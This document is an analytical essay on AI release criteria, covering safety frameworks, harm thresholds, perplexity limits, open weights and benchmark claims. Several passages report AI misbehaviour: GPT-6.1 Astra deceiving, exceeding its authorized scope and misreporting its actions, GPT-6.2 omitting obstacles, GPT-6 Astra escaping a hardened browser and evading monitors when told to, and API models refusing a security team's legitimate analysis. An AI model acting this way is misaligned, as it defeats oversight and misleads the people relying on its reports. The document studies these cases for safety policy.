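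Similar doubts apply to the frameworks as a whole. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 revision. A company that adopted the best practice found among its competitors on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up a good part of the shortfall without new science.

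The combined best practices would score 75% on governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, compared with a median of 20%. They would score only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for measuring AI risk may still need to be invented. The weakest area for a release criterion is how much risk a company will accept, on which every framework scored below 25%. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Many also hedged their most important promises, such as pausing development, with "may consider" or "as appropriate".

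Stelling and colleagues would replace such wording with pairs of thresholds. If a model reaches a stated level on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a stated level on a separate test, and a risk estimate must justify the pairing. Their scores measure companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than their practices. Low scores are also less damning for a field this young than they would be for an airline. Vague wording still matters because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and it is hard to prove that a developer broke a promise to do something "as appropriate".

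### Putting the thresholds in a common unit

Anterola and colleagues propose to compare thresholds by converting them into expected harm, the average damage per year that one would predict. For each way an attack might happen, which they label $j$,

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j,$$

where $N_j$ is the number of attempts per year, $P_j$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the total with the model minus the total without it. Some invented numbers show how the formula works. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $20 million. If a new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $45 million, of which the model added $25 million.

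A cyberattack usually has several phases, such as getting into a network, gaining wider access and stealing data, and it fails if any of them fails. The overall chance of success is therefore the product of the chances at each phase. With four phases that each succeed half the time, about 6% of attacks succeed. A model that raises the chance of success at each phase to 70% lifts the total to 24%, nearly four times as much. A model that does only modestly better on a test of one skill can therefore be much more dangerous.

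Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface, lower if the developer vets its users, and possibly higher for open weights. In the example, the added harm would be $25 million through a public interface, $5 million for vetted users with a factor of 0.2, and $75 million for open weights with a factor of 3. Under a limit of $10 million, the developer could release the model only to vetted users.

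The method's weakness is its uncertain inputs. Anterola and colleagues put worldwide cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, based on an estimate with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, a model that increased cybercrime by 1% would cause $1 billion to $10 billion in additional damage a year. They describe their figures for attack volumes, success rates and release multipliers as illustrative, and they don't intend the calculation to decide releases. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number. For AI that automates AI research, instead of estimating expected harm, they would check whether a model pushes the rate of AI progress above its earlier trend.

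Two models from April 2026 illustrate the case for a common minimum standard. Anterola and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which posed similar dangers but came under different rules. At OpenAI, a model with such abilities reaches the High threshold, and the company must show that its safeguards are sufficient before deployment. Anthropic had no cyber threshold by then, so any restriction on Mythos Preview was a decision the company made for that model. A customer or regulator who knew only that each company had followed its own framework could have inferred very little about which release was riskier. If both companies had accepted a common minimum, it would have applied even to the one with the less demanding framework, and either could still have been stricter.

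### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, hours after the Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation. The company had planned to launch the model in October. People expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help, according to the Journal's report as relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier.

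Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model showed levels of deception that the company considered high, and it would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting the actions it had taken.

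The ability to work well alone would have made GPT-6.1 the better product, but it also made these failings more serious. A person who has to approve every step of a chatbot's work will catch most of its overreach. When an agent can work unaided for hours, people give it a task, passwords and access to files, then rely on its report of what it did. If the agent exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account, they may not find out.

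Neither failing is a capability threshold of the kind described above. The *Preparedness Framework* lists deception under "Undermining Safeguards", among the abilities that OpenAI is still studying. Deception affects a release indirectly, because the argument for the safeguards on a model already rated High or Critical in a tracked area has to hold even though the model may deceive. OpenAI had announced in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and the *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet probably came more from these newer practices than from the 2025 framework.

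In mid-November OpenAI released the next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. It performed worse on two tests because it more often failed to mention that an obstacle, such as a missing file, had kept it from doing the work. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, made these omissions much less common.

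A rule that no model may do worse than its predecessor on any alignment test would explain the September decision, but it would also have prevented the publication of GPT-6.2. It would be a poor rule too, because with dozens of tests, a model that was no worse overall would probably do worse on a few by chance. A developer that followed the rule strictly would rarely publish anything.

OpenAI may instead have ranked the failures by seriousness. An agent that uses an account without permission can do damage directly, and GPT-6.2 had improved on that sort of behavior while GPT-6.1 had got worse. The difference in seriousness is less clear for honesty. GPT-6.1 reported its own actions badly, and GPT-6.2 left out reasons why its work was incomplete. Both failures could lead a user to trust work they shouldn't, although hiding an unauthorized action seems worse than failing to mention a missing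 file.

Another explanation, and the one closest to OpenAI's written policy, is the risk that remains after safeguards. Under the governance framework, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further measures reduce it. For GPT-6.2 it had a measure that worked, at least in Codex. If nothing comparable worked for GPT-6.1 before October, the same rule would explain both decisions. However, safeguard instructions in one product protect only that product's users. A company that builds its own software on GPT-6.2 would have to add similar instructions itself.

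A fixed limit on each kind of misbehavior would also fit both decisions, if GPT-6.1 was above it and GPT-6.2 below. So would a margin like the one in a non-inferiority test, under which a new model may be at most slightly worse than the last published one. A rule that combines seriousness with remaining risk seems most plausible, because it accounts for both the improvement in GPT-6.2's conduct and the added instructions. But OpenAI did not announce a rule before either decision, so outsiders can only infer one from two outcomes, and several rules fit them. It would be hard to predict whether OpenAI would publish a third model that did slightly worse on authorized scope and better on everything else.

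### Safety cases and reviews between stages

One remedy is for the developer to write down its whole argument before it decides. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments that a safety case for an advanced model can rely on: that the model cannot do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it can (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt it (alignment).

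GPT-6 Astra shows how the argument for publishing a model changes as models improve. For most earlier models, OpenAI could rely on inability. In April 2025, it still described its models as too weak to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. After Astra broke out of a hardened browser, OpenAI could no longer make that argument for cyberattacks and had to rely on control and alignment.

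Both arguments were weaker than one would like. The control argument partly depended on monitors that Astra could evade when told to. The alignment argument depended on tests in which the model had behaved well, but it could still behave badly in situations nobody tested. The two arguments can support each other, since a well-behaved model has less reason to evade its monitors and a monitored model has fewer chances to do harm unnoticed. But they are not independent, because a model that was secretly misaligned and good at evasion would defeat both. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the risk by multiplying their small failure rates.

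On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should need structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. This criterion would apply well before publication. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. The company expects full rigor to be difficult because each new level of ability brings behavior that nobody designed. A developer's evidence about its last model may not apply to the next, whereas an aircraft engineer can draw on decades of experience with similar wings.

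*Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, combines safety cases with OpenAI's staged reviews. As OpenAI outlines the stages, the main task is to contain the model during research, to test its alignment and monitor it closely during internal deployment, and to protect against misuse and misbehavior at scale during external deployment. A model that has passed one review still needs new evidence for the next, because a case that supports use by a few thousand employees provides little evidence that the model is safe to release to millions of strangers, some of whom will try to cause harm.

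The early reviews also matter because a model can do damage before anyone publishes it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* traces the changes to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to conclude that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. In August it estimated that this monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

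A written safety case gives people a definite record to refer to in later disagreements. OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. For GPT-6 Astra, a natural condition would be evidence that the model evades monitors without being told to. If such evidence appeared after release, the company would have to justify the release again or restrict the model.

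### Who has to prove what

Much of the argument about safety criteria concerns what to do when the evidence is unclear. A developer can publish a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or withhold it until someone shows that it is safe enough. Both rules lead to the same decision when there is strong evidence either way, but when the evidence is weak, a developer following the first rule would publish the model and one following the second would withhold it.

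In February 2019, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, but had no proof that they would, so it released the model in stages, starting with the smallest version. When it published the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Many researchers had thought the caution excessive from the start, and this finding seemed to prove them right.

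The disagreement returned in March 2025, when OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company presented GPT-2 as an example of its older approach, which had treated its systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now preferred to release models step by step and learn from their use. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, publicly objected that the staged release had been exactly this kind of learning, with the company sharing lessons at each step, and that OpenAI was rewriting its history.

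Brundage's deeper objection was that the page treated concerns as alarmist unless somebody had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", with continued releases as the default. He considered this standard of proof very dangerous for advanced AI. He accepted that releasing GPT-2 all at once would probably have been fine, but he did not think this made it responsible to do so with what the company knew in February 2019.

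Brundage is right about the logic. If a release carries a 5% chance of serious harm, then 19 times out of 20 nothing serious happens, and the caution looks unnecessary afterwards. We can't tell from one uneventful release whether the risk was 5% or zero. GPT-2's staged release is even harder to interpret, because the absence of misuse could mean that the model was harmless or that people had time to prepare. OpenAI's page also has a point, since precautions have drawbacks, and a company that never revised them after uneventful releases would never learn which ones it needed. A long series of such releases would be real evidence about models of similar ability, but much weaker evidence about a far more capable one.

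OpenAI's conduct in 2026 was closer to Brundage's position than to its own 2025 page. In August it acted on a danger that it could not rule out, and in September it cancelled GPT-6.1 because of the model's behavior in tests, before the public had used it. Its final judgment on GPT-6 Astra was less strict. It released the model believing that the safeguards were sufficient, although it had evidence that its monitors could fail.

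The burden should also depend on whether the developer can reverse the decision. OpenAI could still restrict GPT-6 Astra after release, but it could not recall GPT-2's weights once it had published them. Because OpenAI released the smallest of the four GPT-2 models first, a mistake would have exposed the public to the weakest one while OpenAI could still hold back the rest.

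## Safety rules that rely on capability scores or on comparison with other models

Many developers and regulators use capability as a rough guide to danger, as OpenAI did when it published the smallest GPT-2 model first. Their rules excuse weak models from expensive tests or hold strong ones back, so a high score counts against a model, although it would help under a performance criterion. Other rules permit a release if people can already get a comparable model elsewhere.

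### Lighter rules for weaker models

A small company whose model is far behind the leading ones can rarely afford the tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* includes a template that lets such a company start with cheap benchmarks instead. The company fills in a maximum score for each benchmark on two lists. The first list covers general ability, with tests such as MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems), and its maximum scores should be below the best results of early 2024. The second covers skills more closely related to the danger, such as fixing laboratory procedures or finding security flaws in code.

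The company may treat the model as safe to publish with respect to catastrophic risks if the model scores below every limit on both lists and the company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data. If any score is at or above its limit, the company must instead test directly for dangerous abilities, add safeguards to match, and get a third party to approve a safety case before it trains a larger version.

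On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, GPT-4o scored 57.4% and human experts scored 79%. Suppose a company sets its limit at 50% and its new model scores 55%, up from 45%. The product team would call this progress, but passing the limit obliges the company to begin the full evaluation. A company that published only models better than the best rival could never use the exemption.

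METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks measure risk only roughly, so it recommends low limits. The template also gives a company a motive to test its model carelessly, since a poor score keeps it under the lighter rules. To counter this, the company has to publish its scores and consult an outside auditor every few months.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, a developer may class a model as "similarly safe or safer" by comparing it with a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable, instead of with fixed scores. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference between the two models that could be expected to raise that risk.

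METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which turns the code into a sample company policy, exempts the developer from giving outside evaluators access to the model and from the full reassessment that its most capable models otherwise need every six months. The code also waives its security requirements for a model that is weaker than one anyone can download, presumably because a thief would have little reason to steal it.

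OpenAI used a looser version of this reasoning for GPT-4.1, which it released through its API on April 14, 2025. It published no system card, the report on tests and safeguards that usually accompanies a new model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch this was because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Yet GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, about 21 percentage points more than GPT-4o. A month later Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3. OpenAI released o3 and its system card two days after GPT-4.1, so the public had no report on the stronger model either when GPT-4.1 came out.

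OpenAI's April 15 *Preparedness Framework* applies to every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, such as o1 and o3. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The framework also covers smaller updates that unexpectedly increase a model's abilities, so it could arguably have applied to GPT-4.1.

Critics thought that users needed the information regardless of how the model ranked against others. Soon after the release, AI researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after both had been retrained on insecure code. Knowing that o3 was more intelligent would not have helped anyone predict this. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for dangers that grow with ability, such as help with building weapons, but a less capable model can easily behave worse. In May 2025, OpenAI began publishing safety results for GPT-4.1 and other models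 on a shared web page.

"Frontier" is also a relative term. If other models improve, a model can stop being a frontier model without becoming less dangerous, and a developer could then exempt a new model with the same abilities. The fixed limits in METR's template avoid this problem, although fewer new models will fall below them each year.

### Anthropic's reluctance to advance the frontier

Anthropic once delayed releasing a model partly because it would have been too far ahead of the best public models. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic explained that it started to deploy Claude once that gap had narrowed. It also generally withheld research that would speed up progress in AI capabilities. Its main concern was that an impressive release would encourage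 competitors to hurry, whether or not Claude itself was dangerous.

On March 4, 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks. On GPQA, Opus scored 50.4% and GPT-4 35.7%. Some people in the AI safety community accused the company of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, recalled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had led him to understand the same thing. Nobody seems to have produced a written promise, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, adopted in September 2023, had no rule about staying behind competitors.

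Whether Claude 3 advanced the frontier depends on which model it is compared with. Anthropic's table compared Opus with the year-old original GPT-4, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that other engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. On MMLU, Opus led even the original GPT-4 by only 0.4 points. Opus could fairly be described as the best public model or as roughly equal to OpenAI's.

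The dispute was hard to settle because the supposed promise had no measure or threshold. Neither Anthropic nor the people who invested in it or joined it because of such an assurance could show whether the company had honored it.

### Limits on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders proposed a much more explicit ceiling in November 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He thinks most of what modern AI can do comes from training one very good predictor on a huge amount of data, so developers should track progress in prediction.

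A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To measure perplexity, testers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability $p_i$ that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

Researchers call $L$ the log-perplexity or loss. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, $L$ is about 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model were guessing between two equally likely tokens. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. Developers can measure the loss after pre-training, before they use reinforcement learning to train the model to work as an assistant.

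OpenAI published log-perplexities for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on unseen material from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-4o had a log-perplexity of about 0.90, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A fall of 0.2 would take about nine years at the earlier rate and 15 months at the later one.

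The recent acceleration may be less certain than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of unseen text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the shape of the curve was an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it was an artifact but does not rule it out.

Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear in that range, but he expects models there to recognize tests more often and current auditing methods to work less well. He therefore proposes that developers agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

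On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), their main reason is that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. Altman and Brockman also want shared rules so that a cautious company does not fall behind, as they believe OpenAI did when it paused training in September.

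Under a hypothetical limit of 0.70, a developer could proceed with a model that scored 0.72 but would have to hold back one that scored 0.69, even though the second predicts text better. The rule would also take effect much earlier than an ordinary release criterion, because it restricts which models a company may train. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Of the five parts of a criterion, their proposal includes only a measure and part of an evidence requirement.

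### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

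| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A model with a very low loss is almost certainly capable and therefore warrants close examination, but a higher loss does not justify less scrutiny.

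The second drawback is that a developer can manipulate the loss figure. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, reports Kaplan's argument that a company could adjust its training, at almost no cost, to make the loss look worse without weakening the model.

Two companies can also get different figures for equally good models without any manipulation. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's software divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum in the formula above is 90 for both. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second model crosses a limit that the first is far from reaching.

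Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix that problem. However, the companies also measure loss on different texts, and some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Kaplan cautions that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. To set a common limit, developers would need a common test text that they all kept out of their training data.

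The third drawback is that if companies are not allowed to improve pre-training, they will shift research effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's related concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

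Kaplan would track loss, the finished model's capability score, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies to verify the figures. The evasion test is closest to the danger Pachocki has in mind. GPT-6 Astra could already evade its monitors when told to, which no loss figure would have revealed.

Kaplan's examples are strong evidence against using loss as the only limit, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements from the start. The two companies now mainly disagree about which other measurements to use and how much weight to give them. Neither company favors the simplest alternative, a limit on the amount of computing used in training. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, California's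 legal threshold for a frontier model. A limit at that threshold would have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

### Marginal risk and gpt-oss

A perplexity limit applies to a model regardless of how many similar models exist. A marginal-risk rule counts only the harm that a model adds, so the existence of similar models is a reason to publish it. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to write a computer virus, a second model that explains it equally well probably adds little harm. Supporters argue that restricting the second model would hurt its legitimate users and protect almost nobody. Critics reply that the available models may not be safe, since their developers may not have tested them properly.

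OpenAI relied on comparisons when it published the weights of two gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the smaller model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger on a single high-end graphics processor, so many people could retrain them for harmful purposes. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried this themselves. They trained the larger model not to refuse, then used reinforcement learning to make it as good as possible at tasks related to biological threats and at hacking challenges.

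The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High level in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology it did slightly better than other developers' open-weight models, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

The comparison with o3 is the stronger argument. If gpt-oss at its most dangerous is weaker than o3, and o3 is below the High level, then gpt-oss is below it too, regardless of what other companies have released. This assumes that OpenAI attacked its own model as effectively as outsiders ever will, but people who download the weights can keep trying for years with better methods. The comparison with other open-weight models supports publication only if those models do not already pose too much risk.

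Marginal risk also differs between users. A rival may publish weights that a government can run but a lone criminal cannot. Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model whose developer recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run it. Kimi K3's availability is therefore very weak evidence of how much risk a similar model that runs on a laptop would add.

### A model of withholding open weights

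Commey's paper presents a mathematical model in which withholding a dangerous AI model delays only the people who have no other way to get something similar. A hostile state may be able to steal the weights or use a foreign model, while the volunteers who maintain open-source software may have to wait. If so, withholding can delay defenders more than attackers.

Commey compares four policies for a model that is useful for both attack and defense: keeping it behind an API, giving selected defenders early access before a public release, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, but the safeguards may deter casual ones. Each policy brings benefits and some misuse, and publishing the weights adds a one-time penalty because no one can recall them.

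Sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute for a withheld model at a random time. The chance of finding one in the next month is the same however long they have been looking, and the two searches are independent. If group $i$ finds substitutes at a rate of $\lambda_i$ per year, and having the model is worth $q_i$ to it, then an immediate release increases that group's expected capability after $t$ years by

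$$\Delta C_i = q_i e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

The exponential is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. Commey's baseline rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute, so a release helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both. Opportunistic attackers have few other sources, so a release gives them nearly the full value of the model.

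Early access for defenders helps only if they can use the model to put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate $\mu$ and have a head start of $\tau$ years, the chance of this is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right),$$

where $\lambda_S$ is the attackers' rate. At the baseline, where deployment takes about five months on average, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If deployment takes two years on average and attackers need only three months, it succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer head start barely helps.

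At the baseline, early access for defenders followed by a public release was best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards and well ahead of permanent control. Commey also varied 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access in 31.3%, control through an API in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Control was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

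The model does not support a general rule for or against open weights, and Commey does not claim that it does. Its inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the most important ones, such as how quickly attackers find substitutes. The model also assumes that attackers and defenders search independently, which is doubtful because both can download a strong open-weight model on the day a company publishes it.

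Even so, a developer can use the model to identify what it would have to show before claiming that withholding buys time. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, restrictions meant for attackers slowed down the victim. The company's security team tried to analyze the attack with leading models behind commercial APIs, but those models refused to process real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. We can't infer from this one incident how often this happens.

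### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also uses marginal risk to decide how strong the company's own safeguards must be. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards than OpenAI has promised, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

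OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards can reduce the total risk only so far once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision, under which the company would also press the US government for regulation. The objection to such provisions is that one careless company can lower everyone's standards.

OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent such a race to the bottom, but it permits a large drop in protection. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attacks and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 41% and still be more protective. Almost the only limit left would be the requirement not to increase overall risk, which is difficult to apply. Attackers may prefer OpenAI's model because it is cheaper or more reliable, or use both models together. OpenAI would have to show that its model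 adds almost nothing to what the rival's already makes possible.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* the promise to pause training unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models. Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

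Time reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This partly restores the company's older caution about the frontier by making a lead over rivals a reason to slow down. Under this rule, a company in second place with an equally dangerous model would not have to delay.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had seen a draft of the policy and understood the reasons for the change, but he worried that without firm thresholds the danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm. A second objection is that a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is inconvenient, and a promise that lapses whenever competitors continue would not apply then.

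Anthropic's argument has some force, since a pause by one company does less good if others quickly fill the gap. How much less depends on how far ahead that company is and whether others would follow its example, and Anthropic has not published estimates of either. Anthropic can still choose to wait. In late November 2026, it delayed pre-training of its next model by six weeks, according to Faisal. But without a promise, customers and competitors could not have relied on that delay in advance.

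### How small allowances add up

Painter's worry about gradual change applies to any rule that compares each model with the last one. OpenAI made comparisons of this kind when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose that a developer's first model complies with 2% of dangerous requests, and that each later release may be up to 10% worse than the one before. If every release uses the whole allowance, the rate after $n$ releases is

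$$r_n = 2\% \times 1.1^n.$$

The rate is 2.2% after one release, 3.9% after seven and 4.3% after eight, by which point it has more than doubled even though every model passed. A company that publishes a new model each month would reach that rate in eight months. A fixed limit of 2% would have stopped the first release.

Comparing each release only with the one before it is unlikely to reveal the problem. By the same convention used for superiority tests, a developer would need about 39,500 requests per model to distinguish a rate of 2.2% from one of 2%. It would need only about 450 per model to distinguish the eighth release from the original, so a developer that kept its first model and retested against it could find the drift with far fewer requests.

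Small marginal risks also compound across an industry. If eight companies in turn each publish a model that adds 10% to the risk from everything already available, the total risk more than doubles, even though each company can truthfully call its own contribution small. No company's release rule would prevent this unless it also limited total risk.

The EU code restricts which models can serve as a reference. A reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment itself or have been on the market before the code appeared. This makes it harder for a developer to exempt one model because it resembles a reference model, and then exempt the next because it resembles the first.

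## How claims of superior performance are checked and disputed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, supports the claim about intelligence with 34 rows of capability scores. Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's latest model at the time, in 14 of the 16 rows that include a score for Fable 5.1. The exceptions are Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra 61.2.

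Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Astra would have qualified for publication if OpenAI had a rule of publishing only models that beat the best rival on most benchmarks, but not if the rule required beating that rival on the index.

### The software around the model

Of Astra's scores, the one on ARC-AGI-3 drew the most attention. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how few actions the player needs compared with people. OpenAI's table lists 99.9% for Astra, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

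*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, confirms the 99.9% result but also reports one of 62.7%. The two results come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and determines which tools the model has and what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features of OpenAI's API that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations.

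| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
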